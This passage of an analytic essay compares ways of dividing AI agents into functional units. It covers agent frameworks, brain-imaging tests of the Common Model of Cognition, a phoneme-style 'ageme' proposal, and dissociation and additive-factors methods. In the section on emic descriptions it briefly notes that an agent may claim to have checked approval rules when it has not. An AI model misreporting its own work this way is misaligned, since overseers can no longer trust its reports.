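- interaction: state ⊗ action → experience
- update: parameters ⊗ experience → parameters

The agent uses its current parameters to choose an action, experiences the result, and adjusts the parameters. This description doesn't specify whether the policy plans ahead or only reacts. It also leaves out perception, because the agent is given its state directly.

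These operations form an architecture's syntax, which de los Riscos and colleagues separate from its knowledge layer. They imagine two doctors who both observe, decide, act and evaluate. When a treatment starts to fail, one doctor can conclude that a single diagnosis covers two diseases, while the other can only revise the treatment's estimated success rate, say from 80% to 60%. The same ordinary flow chart would describe both doctors. Two navigation robots may also share a learning rule but differ in syntax. After a slow journey, one updates its whole model of the city, while the other updates only the part responsible for the error, such as its traffic estimates.

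A third layer contains constraints that a real agent must satisfy to count as an example of the architecture. In reinforcement learning, one constraint is usually that the estimated value of a situation must agree with the expected reward plus the estimated value of what comes next. De los Riscos and colleagues present the framework in what they call a working paper, and they plan to replace its current formal account of the properties of architectures.

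### Where the lists agree and where they cross

Owen Cotton-Barratt and a co-author expect any effective agent to have four features in some form: goals, situational awareness, planning capacity and implementation capacity (the means of carrying out a plan). They wanted to map the kinds of AI agent that people could build, including ones quite unlike a single person.

| Description | What it separates | Purpose | Place of planning | Perceiving and understanding |
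|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-desire-intention models | Beliefs, desires, intentions | Explain and program commitment | In intentions, often with plans written in advance | Both contribute to beliefs |
| Common Model of Cognition | Perception, action, three memories | Record a consensus about human-like minds | No component of its own | Perception is separate |
| CoALA, by Sumers and colleagues | Memories, actions, decision procedure | Compare and design language agents | A stage of each decision cycle | Grounding takes in observations, reasoning interprets them |
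| Cotton-Barratt's four features | Goals, situational awareness, planning, implementation | Map possible AI agents | A feature of its own | Both in situational awareness |
| Five subsystems of Dao and colleagues | Perception, reasoning, action, learning, communication | Repair recurring design faults | In reasoning and world model | Separate subsystems |
| Two axes of Huang and Zhou | Seven functions, six arrangements | Distinguish designs that look alike | Split between reasoning and action | Perception selects information, reasoning deliberates |
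| Reinforcement learning in de los Riscos and colleagues | Policy, interaction, update | Compare architectures mathematically | Possibly inside the policy | Outside the description |

Every description covers what the agent knows, how it decides and how it acts, but the descriptions differ on other functions. Sumers, Dao and the reinforcement learning example list learning separately, while the Common Model attaches it to the memories. Only the belief-desire-intention models and Cotton-Barratt's scheme have a separate category for goals. The belief-desire-intention models alone treat commitment as a basic category, and only Huang and Zhou's list does the same for governance, meaning limits and oversight.

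An agent can have a function even if its description has no category for it. In CoALA, for instance, working memory holds the agent's current goals. None of the seven descriptions has a main category for stopping, one of the bridge agent's four functions. The closest match is the rule for dropping an intention.

Planning crosses the most category boundaries. Huang and Zhou define reasoning as how an agent deliberates and decides, yet they put the "Plan-and-Execute" pattern under action. This is understandable because the pattern includes carrying out the plan, but an engineer who looked only under reasoning would not find it. The term "grounding" can also mislead, because Dao and colleagues place it under perception, whereas in CoALA it also covers everything the agent does to the outside world.

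The boundary between perceiving and understanding is harder to settle by agreeing on words. One reader of Cotton-Barratt's proposal suggested dividing situational awareness into observation and understanding, as engineers do when describing a control loop. According to the reply, the scheme had left out perception, but the division probably wouldn't be clean, because several layers of interpretation have already happened by the time a person is aware of looking at something.

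In some language agents, a separate program turns an image into a written description, and the language model reasons about the text. In others, the model receives the image directly. Sumers and colleagues note that converting images to text loses information, while direct input ties reasoning to a particular kind of input and makes the agent harder to update. Separate parts may therefore carry out perception and understanding in one agent, while the two functions may be hard to tell apart in another.

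Moving the line between an agent and its environment can change how a function is classified. Sumers and colleagues ask whether Wikipedia is an agent's memory or part of its environment, and suggest deciding by who controls it. The live site is external because other people can change it, but a private copy that only the agent can edit would be a memory. If the bridge agent switched to such a copy, looking something up would change from an external action to retrieval, even if the search program stayed the same. Sumers and colleagues apply a similar test to an agent that uses one prompt to propose ideas and another to evaluate them. The prompts are parts of one agent if they depend on each other, but if each is useful alone, it may be better to speak of two agents.

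### Tangled in one agent, separate in another

Cotton-Barratt claims that the scheme's four features may form an "intertwined mess" in a given agent, so that nobody could point to its goals or its planning separately. The features are still potentially separable, because other agents could exist in which a different component supplies each feature.

The main example is a client who has goals, knows the situation and can act, but leaves the planning to an adviser. Planning capacity, on this view, takes a description of a situation and a goal as input and returns a description of an action. The client supplies the input and carries out the action. Other arrangements divide these features differently. A doctor who runs tests and prescribes home treatment supplies situational awareness as well as planning, and a doctor treating a patient in a coma supplies everything except the goals.

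These examples show that one agent can plan for another's goals. They are weaker evidence that planning can exist without goals, because a human adviser has goals too and merely sets them aside, sometimes imperfectly. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that it may be difficult to build a strong general planner without accidentally building in some goals. A route planner such as Google Maps is a clearer example of planning without goals, since it finds routes to the user's destination and there is little reason to think it has goals of its own, but it can plan only journeys.

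The reader who wanted to divide situational awareness also doubted that such parts would combine freely. What an agent needs to know depends on its goals, and a capable agent makes plans to find out more, so awareness, goals and the means of acting affect one another. Different subsystems could still perform these functions, but subsystems that had adapted to each other should work better than an arbitrary mixture. The reader cited bureaucracies and some applications of AI as evidence, but admitted that it was hard to say how much worse the mixture would work.

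Suppose an engineer gives the bridge agent's planning to a separate model that has no information about the search program. That model might write a sensible plan that begins with the minutes of the council that approved the bridge, which the search program can't reach. Separating the planning would then have made the agent worse. The engineer could fix this by giving the planner a description of what the search program can do, but the two components would then depend on each other again.

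Both sides can be right, since one side's claim is about which agents are possible and the other's is about which agents work well. Neither claim establishes what is inside an existing agent. The agent structure problem is the further question of whether a trained network that behaves like an agent must also contain separable goals and planning.

### Testing a list against the brain

The Common Model describes human-like minds, so researchers can compare it with human brains. In *Analysis of the Human Connectome Data*, Stocco, Sibert and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging scans of 200 people performing seven tasks that covered a wide range of mental abilities. These scans track changes in blood flow that accompany neural activity.

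They began by matching each component of the model to part of the brain. *Increased Basal Ganglia Modulatory Effective Connectivity Observed in Resting-State fMRI*, a later study of Parkinson's disease that uses the same model, gives these matches as follows.

| Component | Brain region |
|---|---|
| Long-term memory | Hippocampus and medial temporal lobe |
| Working memory | Prefrontal cortex |
| Procedural memory | Basal ganglia |
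| Perception | Visual, auditory and other sensory cortices |
| Action | Motor cortex |

Stocco and colleagues then translated the model's links between components into predictions about which regions influence which. They used dynamic causal modelling, which in its linear form describes neural activity with an equation much like the ones for Simon's rooms:

d*x*/d*t* = *Ax* + *Cu*.

Here *x* lists each region's activity, *u* represents the task, and *C* describes how the task affects each region. Each number in the table *A* gives the influence of one region on another, and an architecture specifies which of these numbers may differ from zero. Further equations predict the scanner's signal from the neural activity. A Bayesian comparison then favours the architecture that best accounts for the recordings without needless complexity.

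The Common Model was compared with six alternatives, all based on earlier proposals in neuroscience. Three were hierarchies, and three were hub-and-spoke layouts, in which the other regions communicate through a central one. The Common Model did far better than every alternative, both within each task and across all seven.

This is good evidence for the model's pattern of connections but weaker evidence for its list of five functions. A Bayesian comparison requires every model to account for the same recordings, so the choice of regions and the decision that the prefrontal cortex stands for working memory both come before the test. Someone who gave the five regions other names but kept the connections would get the same result. The six rival models are also a small sample of the possible layouts.

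Later work addresses part of this. Hake, Sibert and Stocco inferred connections from the same task data without starting from the Common Model, and the resulting network shared many of the model's connections. *The Structured Mind at Rest* reports that the Common Model also gave the best account of brain activity at rest, although connection strengths changed between tasks and between task and rest. A layout that persists at rest might be a stable architecture for thought. It might also partly reflect how the brain's wiring constrains any kind of activity, which would make the names of the functions matter less.

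A longer list of functions would be harder to test. *Opportunities and Challenges in Applying Generative Methods* points out that researchers will need methods that can handle more components and connections as the Common Model grows.

### When one region serves many functions

Neuroscientists have argued for two decades about whether their list of mental functions, which they call a cognitive ontology, is the right one to look for in the brain. The debate began because imaging studies kept linking the same region to different functions, depending on what the experimenters were studying.

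In 2006, Russell Poldrack worked out what this does to a common form of reasoning. Experimenters often see activity in a region associated with some function and infer that the participants were using that function. Poldrack examined Broca's area, a region of the frontal lobe long associated with language, in a database of published results. It was active in 166 of 869 comparisons involving language, or about 19%, and in 199 of 2,353 other comparisons, or about 8.5%. For someone who starts out thinking that language is as likely as not to be involved, seeing activity there raises the probability to

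0.191 / (0.191 + 0.085) ≈ 0.69.

Activity in Broca's area is therefore evidence of language, but not strong evidence.

In 2005, Cathy Price and Karl Friston proposed a remedy. One of their examples was a region towards the back of the left temporal lobe that responds when people read words, name pictures and do several other tasks. They recommended a label general enough to cover all of these tasks, and suggested "sensorimotor integration". But a label that broad may fit many other regions equally well, in which case it no longer explains what is special about this one.

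Poldrack attributed more of the problem to the list of mental functions. Terms such as "working memory" came from psychology before brain scanning existed, and he argued that researchers should set out their mental categories explicitly so that they could revise or replace some in light of evidence. In a 2010 review, Michael Anderson found that a typical region of the cortex was active in tasks from most of the domains he examined, including ones as different as language and action. He argued that the brain regularly reuses old circuits for new purposes, and he later favoured describing a region by its whole profile of activity across tasks rather than by a single function.

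Larger summaries of the evidence don't remove the problem. Luppi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive cartography of mammalian brains using meta-analysis of AI experts*, used large language models to summarise what the literature reports about the functions of each brain region, and found that the effects of lesions and electrical stimulation supported the resulting maps. Such a map can show that a region matters for memory as researchers now understand it, but it is less suited to showing that "memory" is the wrong category, because the literature it draws on already uses the word.

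The same choice arises for the bridge agent's language model, which is active during planning, checking and part of stopping. Following Price and Friston, one could give it a single broad function, such as continuing text. That description is accurate but does little to explain why the agent catches some errors and misses others. Anderson's approach would be to record how much the model contributes to each job. Poldrack's would be to leave open the possibility that planning and checking are the wrong categories for what happens inside the model.

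## What would make a unit of agency minimal and contrastive?

Researchers have not agreed on how finely to divide an agent's work. Linguists once had a similar problem with speech, which is a continuous stream of sound in which no two events are exactly alike, yet many alphabets represent it with a few dozen letters. In the first half of the twentieth century, linguists worked out how to decide which differences between sounds distinguish words in a given language, and they called the resulting units phonemes. A recent proposal applies the same method to agents.

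### How linguists find phonemes

"Pat" and "bat" are a minimal pair. According to course material from Minnesota State University Moorhead, the words in such a pair have the same sounds in the same order except for one, and that difference changes the meaning. The pair shows that *p* and *b* contrast in English and so belong to different phonemes. Linguists can use this test without a theory of meaning, because they only need English speakers to recognise two different words.

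Other differences in sound never distinguish two English words. The *p* of "pin" comes with a puff of air, and the *p* of "spin" doesn't. The puff is present at the start of a word and missing after *s*, so the two sounds never occur in the same position. Linguists call this complementary distribution, and they treat the two sounds as variants, or allophones, of one phoneme. In Hindi the same difference does distinguish words, since *pal* means "moment" and *phal*, with the puff, means "fruit", so phonemes have to be defined separately for each language.

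According to Macquarie University's *Phoneme and allophone*, variants of one phoneme must be phonetically similar as well as in complementary distribution, though it can be unclear what counts as similar. The *h* of "hat" occurs only at the start of a syllable and the *ng* of "sing" only at the end, so they never contrast, but hardly anyone would call them the same phoneme. When a sound could belong to either of two phonemes, the American linguist Morris Swadesh assigned it to the one it resembled more, in a procedure he published in 1934 (Anderson 2021, *Phonology in the Twentieth Century*).

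A year later, W. Freeman Twaddell argued that this doesn't always break the tie. The *p* of "spin" resembles the *p* of "pin" because the vocal cords don't vibrate, but it resembles *b* because it has no puff of air. Twaddell found as much phonetic reason to assign it to *b* as to *p*. English spelling uses a *p*, but "sbin" would distinguish the word from all others just as well.

Roman Jakobson and Nikolai Trubetzkoy analysed phonemes into distinctive features. One such feature is voicing, the vibration of the vocal cords, which separates *b* from *p*, *d* from *t* and *g* from *k*. A single feature can therefore distinguish two words, so a phoneme is minimal only in the sense that one can't divide it into shorter stretches of sound that each contrast with something. The *p* of "pat" can't be divided this way because its features all occur at once.

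### From sounds to behaviour

In the 1950s, the American linguist Kenneth Pike extended the method to everything people do. He formed the words "etic" and "emic" by dropping the part of "phonetic" and "phonemic" that refers to sound (Mostowlansky and Rota 2020, *Emic and etic*). An etic description uses categories that a researcher fixes in advance to compare all cultures, much as the International Phonetic Alphabet covers the sounds of all languages. An emic description uses the distinctions that matter to the members of one culture. Pike's example was a pair of identical statements in a parliament, which are etically the same but emically different because one is meant to help a bill pass and the other to delay it.

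The anthropologist Marvin Harris adopted Pike's terms but disagreed about which kind of description mattered more. Farmers in southern India said they fed all calves alike, and explained that male calves were much more likely to die because they were weaker. Harris concluded that the farmers were culling the males, which had no economic use there, by pulling them away from their mothers' teats. Pike held that a scientist's etic categories are only the emic categories of the scientific community.

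An emic description of an agent would use the distinctions that affect how the agent proceeds, but Harris's example of the calves is a reason not to rely on the agent's own account of them. An agent may write that it has checked the approval rules when it hasn't. In Pike's terms, "monitoring" and "repair" are categories used by the engineers who study agents, and they may or may not correspond to distinctions in how an agent works.

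### The ageme

Dmitry Vostokov's *Agemic AI vs. Agentic AI* proposes looking for phonemes of agency. Vostokov works on diagnosing software faults from the records that software leaves behind. The article is undated, but he credits GPT-5.4 with help in drafting it, which places it in 2026. He defines an ageme as "the smallest functionally contrastive unit of agency in an AI system". A program step or a component may realise an ageme, but is not itself one.

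His twelve candidates are committing to a goal, forming a plan, choosing an action, retrieving information, using a tool, perceiving the environment, updating memory, self-monitoring, recovering from errors, delegating work, closure and termination. Vostokov doesn't claim that all of these are agemes. Each has to satisfy five criteria, and a sixth strengthens the case:

- **Contrast.** Adding, removing or replacing the unit changes how the agency is organised, and not only how someone has implemented it.
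- **Plural realisation.** More than one concrete mechanism can realise the unit.
- **Minimality.** One can't divide it into smaller units that preserve the same contrastive role.
- **Reuse.** It can enter into many larger patterns and isn't tied to one stage of one workflow.
- **Diagnostic yield.** Describing an episode in terms of the unit explains success or failure better than an ordinary description of the workflow does.
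- **Opposition (optional).** The unit belongs to a system of opposites or complements whose disruption is a sign of trouble.

Plural realisation corresponds to the two kinds of *p*. Vostokov suggests that one agent might repair its mistakes by criticising its own work, another by using feedback from an evaluator, and a third by running a step again under constraints. The criterion of opposition comes from his earlier work on software logs, where messages are often paired, such as "open" and "close". A log that shows a file opening but never closing points to a fault.

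In his invented example, two agents are asked whether an organisation's EU data-retention policy allows it to keep the IP addresses from failed logins for more than 90 days. Both can search an index of policies by keyword and summarise what they find.

| Stage | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Receives the question and divides it into three subtasks | Receives the question |
| First search | Finds the logging standard and reads that the limit is 90 days | Does the same |
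| Second search | Finds the exceptions policy and reads that security investigations may extend the limit with approval | Finds the same policy and reads that security investigations may extend the limit |
| Check | Compares the clauses and notes that it hasn't verified the approval requirement | None |
| Third document | Reads that the data protection officer and the security team must approve | None |
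| Answer | No general retention beyond 90 days, and an extension only through the approved investigation workflow | Yes, for security reasons |

Vostokov then transcribes each episode, as a linguist would write down a word in phonemes. G stands for goal commitment, P for plan formation, R for retrieval, M for monitoring, F for failure repair and O for closure. Agent A becomes

G → P → R → M → R → M → F → R → M → O.

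Vostokov also compresses this transcription to G → P → R → M → F → O. Agent B becomes

G → R → O, or "at most" G → R → E → O.

Vostokov concludes that Agent B retrieved documents without stable monitoring and that no cycle of repair governed its answer. Someone describing the failure in ordinary terms might say only that Agent B missed a detail or didn't search enough. Vostokov also imagines an Agent C that searches by similarity of meaning instead of by keyword. If it went through the same sequence as Agent A, the two would be equivalent as agents in his sense, despite their different tools.

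### Do the transcriptions follow from the traces?

The key doesn't define E. It presumably stands for generating or executing the answer, since Vostokov says the choice between B's two transcriptions depends on how one treats answer generation. But Agent A also formulates an answer before returning it, and its transcription has no E.

Monitoring is also transcribed inconsistently, which is harder to excuse. In the traces behind the table, both agents carry out a step called "inspect clause" on the same sentence about the 90-day limit. Judging by its position, the first M in Agent A's transcription must stand for that step, but Agent B's transcription has no symbol for it. If the step were marked M for Agent B too, its sequence would be G → R → M → R → M → O. Agent B would then no longer count as retrieving without monitoring, though it would still lack a plan and a repair.

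Inspecting a clause could perhaps be monitoring in Agent A and only reading in Agent B, but defending that difference would require evidence from outside the episode. In 1934, George Trager used evidence from outside a word to defend a similar distinction in Russian. The words *rot* ("mouth") and *rod* ("kind") both end in a *t* sound, but he argued that the two final sounds are different phonemes to speakers because a *d* appears in other forms of *rod*. The corresponding evidence for Agent B would be its behaviour in other situations, such as whether it searches again when two clauses plainly contradict each other, but Vostokov gives only one episode.

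The two agents also read different words in the exceptions policy. The clause that Agent A inspects includes "with approval", and the one that Agent B inspects doesn't, so Agent B could hardly have noticed that this condition was unverified. The search tool may have returned a shortened passage, or, if the quoted words are Agent B's summary, the agent dropped the condition when it read the policy. Either way, something went wrong before there was anything to repair. An engineer comparing the two traces line by line could see this, but the transcriptions omit the difference because both searches are written as R. This example therefore doesn't satisfy Vostokov's own criterion of diagnostic yield.

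American linguists of Swadesh's generation came to insist that anyone who applied an explicit procedure to the same data should reach the same analysis. Vostokov gives criteria for choosing units, but no procedure for dividing a trace into steps or assigning a symbol to each. His categories also overlap. A keyword search is both retrieval and tool invocation, whereas a phonemic analysis normally assigns each sound to one phoneme. One could test whether his method is replicable by giving several people the same traces and measuring how often their transcriptions agree.

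### What plays the part of meaning?

People hear "pat" and "bat" as different words whether or not they know about phonemes, so the evidence for that contrast is independent of the theory. Vostokov's criterion of contrast has no such support, because it tests whether a unit changes the organisation of agency, which is what the agemes are supposed to describe. When monitoring is missing, whether someone sees a change of organisation or only a change of detail will depend on whether they already believe that monitoring is a unit.

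Results, the most obvious replacement for meaning, don't reliably show whether two agents function differently. Agents A and B give different answers, but if the exceptions policy had required no approval, they might have given the same answer, even though only one of them could repair its mistakes. A single agent may also answer the same question differently on two runs, because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

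An agent's behavior across a range of situations would be better evidence. Two agents would differ in repair if one reliably corrected its course in some class of situations, such as policies with easily overlooked conditions, and the other didn't. This fits Cummins's view that a function is relative to the capacity one wants to explain. It also means that the choice of situations affects which units one finds. An analyst whose test questions contained no easily overlooked conditions would have no reason to include repair. The evidence would consist of success rates, perhaps 88% against 92%, so the analyst would also have to decide how large a difference counts.

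The test for variants doesn't transfer easily either. In both of Vostokov's transcriptions, goal commitment comes only at the beginning and closure only at the end, so they never occur in the same position, just like *h* and *ng*. Linguists treat *h* and *ng* as separate units because they sound so different. An analyst of agents would have to treat goal commitment and closure as separate units because they do different things, but the method was meant to establish that difference.

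Comparing agents raises a further difficulty. Contrast holds within a language, so it can't settle whether an English *p* is the same phoneme as a Hindi one, which belongs to a different set of alternatives. Vostokov's claim that Agents A and C are equivalent is the same kind of comparison. Jakobson and Trubetzkoy hoped to compare sound systems using universal features. Many American linguists doubted that any were available, and Martin Joos wrote in 1957 that languages "could differ from each other without limit and in unpredictable ways". Nobody has yet proposed a well-tested set of universal features for agents. A more modest option would be to treat a family of agents with interchangeable components as the counterpart of a language. If Agent C's repair mechanism worked equally well inside Agent A, that would be some reason to call the two agents' repair mechanisms variants of one unit.

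The phoneme may also be the wrong model for a unit of agency. The *p* in "pat" has no meaning of its own and only distinguishes the word from others. But checking a draft contributes something to the agent's work, so a function is more like a morpheme, the smallest meaningful piece of a word, such as "un-" or "happy". Languages typically have a few dozen phonemes but thousands of morphemes, and speakers keep adding new morphemes. If the units of agency are like morphemes, there is no reason to expect a short and complete list of them.

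### Is repair one unit or two?

Something whose removal makes a difference may still be more than one unit. Taking the first two sounds off "spray" leaves "ray", which is a different word. But English also has "pray", which shows that *s* and *p* each make a difference of their own. One such intermediate word is enough to reveal the division, so it doesn't matter that English has no "sray".

Repair can be divided in the same way into detecting a problem and changing what the agent does in response. An intermediate agent would notice that it hadn't verified the approval requirement but answer anyway, perhaps with a warning. In the opposite case, an agent tries again without having detected a problem. Vostokov calls this blind repetition and distinguishes it from genuine repair, which he says requires monitoring, evaluation and revision.

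He might reply that repair is still minimal, because neither half alone has the contrastive role of the whole. But the criterion would then exclude very little. The *sp* of "spray" would also be minimal, since neither sound alone turns "ray" into "spray".

Agent A's transcription seems to separate the two halves. The F comes where the agent notices the unverified condition, and the new search that follows has its own R. The compressed form keeps only the first appearance of each symbol, so it loses the later R, and with it the evidence that the agent acted on what it noticed. If F can stand for noticing alone, an agent that noticed the unverified condition and answered anyway would have the same compressed transcription as Agent A.

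Detecting can be divided further, into tracking what a clause requires, tracking what the agent has verified, and comparing the two. Dennett divides agents into teams of ever simpler sub-agents, so the division could continue well beyond this. Phonologists stop dividing words into shorter stretches when the pieces no longer distinguish one word from another. An analyst of agents could stop when no agent being studied has one piece without the other, but the stopping point would then depend on which agents are studied, since a new agent might separate two functions that had always occurred together.

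Distinctive features show that a unit can also be divided without splitting it into successive steps. Perhaps monitoring and detecting a failure are the same operation, a check, with two possible outcomes. The outcome would then be a feature of the check, as voicing is a feature of *b*.

### More than one adequate inventory

Agent A's work can be divided in several reasonable ways. Yuen Ren Chao made a similar point about speech in *The Non-uniqueness of Phonemic Solutions of Phonetic Systems* (1934), arguing that the same body of speech can generally be divided into more than one adequate set of phonemes. The facts about which sounds occur where, and which differences distinguish words, don't determine a single answer. An analyst may want few phonemes, a symmetrical system, or a system that matches speakers' sense of which sounds are the same, and these aims can conflict.

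The usual example comes from Mandarin. The *j* in "Beijing" occurs only before a vowel like that in "see" or a sound like the French *u*. The consonants written *g*, *z* and *zh* in the pinyin spelling system never occur before these sounds, so *j* is in complementary distribution with all three. One could treat it as a variant of any of them or as a separate phoneme. Pinyin gives it its own letter. An earlier system that Chao helped devise uses one letter for both *j* and *zh*, and readers can tell which sound to make from the vowel that follows.

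Linguists face a similar choice with English vowels. They can treat the vowel of "beat" as a separate phoneme from that of "bit", or as the vowel of "bit" followed by the *y* of "yes". The second analysis needs one fewer vowel because it reuses a sound that English needs anyway. Partly because of such choices, linguists have counted from 11 to 27 vowels in the same standard British accent.

Chao concluded that such solutions are better or worse for particular purposes, rather than simply correct or incorrect. Some are still unacceptable. An analysis that wrote "pat" and "bat" the same way would lose a distinction that English speakers make, whatever its purpose.

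The same thing happens with Agent A. Here are three inventories that would each describe its episode.

| Inventory | Transcription of Agent A |
|---|---|
| Vostokov's, with F followed by a separate retrieval | G → P → R → M → R → M → F → R → M → O |
| Repair as a single unit that includes the new retrieval | G → P → R → M → R → M → F → M → O |
| No separate repair, only checks (C) that pass (+) or fail (−) | G → P → R → C+ → R → C− → R → C+ → O |

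For this episode, a simple rule translates each line into the others. The third inventory treats repair as a failed check followed by another retrieval. This inventory has one fewer basic unit than the first but adds a feature, and it shows the outcome of every check. The second is the most convenient for counting how often an agent repairs its work. For Agent A, there seems to be no fact that would make one of them the right inventory.

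Further evidence can still rule out an inventory. Suppose another agent answers even after its check fails. The first inventory can record this as F → O and the third as C− → O. The second cannot, because its F includes a new retrieval, so it would need another unit. An inventory is therefore adequate for a given range of agents, just as a set of phonemes is adequate for a particular body of speech.

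Two published lists of agent functions could therefore both be adequate, even if they differ in length and in where they divide one function from another. They disagree in substance if one can express a difference in behaviour that the other can't, or if they lead to different predictions about the effects of changing the agent. Otherwise they may be two descriptions of the same thing. Evidence from inside an agent could favour one list, although trained neural networks can also be divided into parts in more than one way.

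Twaddell drew a more radical conclusion from his doubts about the *p* of "spin". He regarded phonemes as fictions that linguists find useful, and thought the real facts were the contrasts available in each position. At the start of a word, English speakers can choose between *p* and *b*. After *s* they cannot, so he declined to identify the sound there with either one. The same reasoning may apply to some questions about agents. Vostokov lists closure, meaning that the agent has completed its task, separately from termination, meaning only that it has stopped. If an agent's code always ends the run after five steps, the agent has no choice between them, and there may be no answer to which one it performs.

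### A minimal pair of agents

Vostokov calls his framework preliminary and says it most needs empirical work, including comparisons of traces and demonstrations that his descriptions explain more than ordinary ones. His own two agents could not supply this, even if they were real. They differ in whether they plan, what text they read, whether they compare clauses and how many documents they retrieve, whereas a minimal pair such as "pat" and "bat" differs in only one sound. Comparing the agents therefore can't show which difference caused the wrong answer.

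A minimal pair would start as two copies of one agent, with the same model, instructions, tools, documents and step limit. After reading the documents, both copies would look for conditions they hadn't yet verified. If the first copy found one, it would search again to verify it. In the second copy, the code would record the finding where the model couldn't see it and go on to the answer, so the copies would differ only in revising. Deleting the whole check from the second copy would be simpler, but the copies would then differ in both detection and revising.

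The questions should come in pairs too. One version of a policy would allow longer retention only with approval, and the other would be identical except that it required no approval. Each copy would answer every question many times, because results could vary by chance from run to run. If revision is named accurately, the first copy should do better on the policies with a hidden condition and no better on the rest. An advantage on both kinds of policy would suggest that the extra search helps for some other reason, perhaps because the agent reads more. A third copy that searched again equally often, but at random moments, would help separate these explanations. Experiments that remove components from agents, one at a time and in combination, measure effects of this kind.

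The same setup could test for variants. An engineer could replace the first copy's check with a separate evaluator model and rerun all the questions. If the new agent succeeded and failed on the same kinds of question, within a margin chosen beforehand, the two checks would be variants of one unit, like the two kinds of *p*. If the evaluator caught missing approvals but overlooked expired ones, while the original check did the reverse, the two checks would contrast. To test for reuse, the engineer could put the same mechanism into an agent that writes programs, where it would look for requirements that no test had covered.

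Even this pair would differ from "pat" and "bat", because changing the first sound of "pat" leaves the other two as they were, while changing one branch in an agent's code can change everything the agent does afterwards. Each step depends on the ones before it, so two agents that differ in a single line may leave traces that differ in a dozen places. Two agents with little in common may also leave similar traces. The pair therefore has to be minimal in how the agents are built, which can't be determined from their traces alone. An engineer can ensure this in a scaffold by changing one line of code, but a trained network has no line of code for revising that could be changed.

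## How can one test whether two functions are separate?

Neuropsychologists can't make two brains that differ in a single respect, as engineers can with agents, so they have studied which abilities people lose after strokes and injuries. Ablation, which means removing or disabling a component to see what changes, applies the same reasoning to machines and can go wrong in the same ways.

### Single and double dissociation

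A patient shows a single dissociation when brain damage impairs one ability and spares another. For example, someone may lose the ability to speak fluently but still understand speech. This can happen even if both abilities depend on the same parts of the brain, because speaking may be harder. If speaking needed more of a shared resource, mild damage would affect it first. Similarly, if an engineer gives the bridge agent a weaker model, the agent may stop catching errors in its drafts but still write good plans, only because catching errors is harder.

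In a double dissociation, another patient shows the opposite pattern. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the classic example. Damage to Broca's area impairs speaking, while damage to Wernicke's area, farther back in the brain, impairs understanding speech. Difficulty alone can't explain both patients, because speaking would have to be both harder and easier than understanding. Many researchers have therefore taken double dissociations as evidence of separate modules.

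However, a system without such modules can produce the same pattern. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, used a neural network that had learned to derive a word's meaning from its spelling. As *Commentary on Thomas* describes it, the network had feed-forward connections, which carry signals in one direction, and recurrent connections, which feed activity back. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words, so they depended more on the recurrent connections and less on the feed-forward ones. Damage to the feed-forward connections mainly impaired abstract words, and damage to the recurrent connections mainly impaired concrete words. But the network used both sets of connections for both kinds of word, so neither set was a module for one kind.

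Chance can also produce double dissociations. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with a single route and mechanism, in which apparent double dissociations were the two tails of a bell curve. If someone damages enough copies of such a network, a few will do unusually badly on one kind of item and a few on the other, so a researcher looking for striking cases will find both.

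The same doubt applies to human memory. *Dissociating visuo-spatial and verbal working memory* reports that a model with no dedicated verbal or spatial module could reproduce a double dissociation between the two kinds of memory by assuming that the tasks differ in the features people encode. Nick Chater, a cognitive scientist, concludes that double dissociation isn't a generally reliable way to reveal cognitive structure, and that each case needs other evidence. A double dissociation still counts against the simplest alternative, that one task is just harder than the other.

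### Additive factors

Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, describes another problem with dissociations, which is that they usually compare two tasks, each of which may involve several processes. Identifying those processes requires a theory of each task, and the dissociation hardly tests these theories. Sternberg preferred to divide the process that people use for a single task, and in 1969 he introduced the additive-factors method for doing this.

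*Timing the Brain* (Posner, 2005) illustrates the method with an experiment by Stanislas Dehaene, in which people decided whether a number was above or below five. Suppose they first identify the number, then compare it with five, and then respond. Spelling the number out ("three" instead of "3") should slow only the identification, and choosing a number close to five should slow only the comparison. If each stage starts when the previous one ends, the total time is the sum of the stage times, so making both changes should delay the response by the sum of the two delays. The result would look like this, with invented times in milliseconds:

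| | Far from five | Close to five | Extra time when close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 400 | 430 | 30 |
| Spelled-out word | 460 | 490 | 30 |

One can check for an interaction by taking the time with both difficulties, subtracting the two times with one difficulty, and adding the time with neither:

490 − 460 − 430 + 400 = 0.

If spelled-out numbers close to five had taken 530 milliseconds, closeness would have slowed responses by 30 milliseconds for digits but 70 for words. That 40-millisecond difference would suggest that spelling and closeness affect some stage in common. In Dehaene's actual experiment, the effects of spelling, closeness and responding hand were additive.

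Additive effects on reaction time are evidence for separate stages, but not proof. Sternberg (2013), in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects*, discusses a version of the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a printed word and take longer if the word names another colour. Paler colours also slow them down, and the two delays add. Stafford and Gurney had claimed that a model with a single process could produce this result too. Sternberg replied that the effects in their simulation weren't additive. As the colours became stronger, the delay from a conflicting word should have stayed constant, but it fell from 1.77 to 1.00 and then rose to 1.47 (in arbitrary units).

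Some models without strict stages also predict additive times, such as those in which one process can begin before the previous one has finished. Sternberg notes that all of these models still contain distinct processes, each influenced by a different factor. Additive times are therefore better evidence that two processes are distinct than that one ends before the other begins.

The method also finds processes rather than the parts that carry them out. Someone reading a word may identify a letter and later revise that judgement using the letters around it. These could be separate stages even if the same part of the brain does both. Kersten (2016), in *Process vs. Processor Accounts of Stage Models*, describes such stages as "*actions* rather than *actors*". Similarly, planning and checking could be separate processes in the bridge agent even though one language model does both.

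### Separate modifiability

Sternberg later proposed a more general criterion, separate modifiability. Two parts of a process are separate if one can change each without changing the other. He calls such parts modules, though they are processes, not components.

To test whether looking up and checking are separate processes in the bridge agent, an engineer needs a measure of each process and a change that should affect only one of them. If the processes are separate, the results should be as follows.

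| Change to the agent | Share of searches that find the right page | Share of wrong drafts that the check rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Better search index | Changes | Stays the same |
| Stricter checking instruction | Stays the same | Changes |

Sternberg explains why all four results matter. If the engineer tried only the better index, the share of rejected drafts might stay the same because it was too crude a measure to detect a change in checking. The stricter instruction does change that share, which removes the doubt. The remaining result, that the stricter instruction does not affect searching, is needed to show that checking can change by itself.

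A claim that a function stayed the same needs as much evidence as a claim that it changed. Small experiments often fail to detect real effects, so Sternberg recommends working out how large a change the experiment could have missed. If an agent answers about half of 100 questions correctly, the margin of error on its score is about plus or minus ten percentage points.

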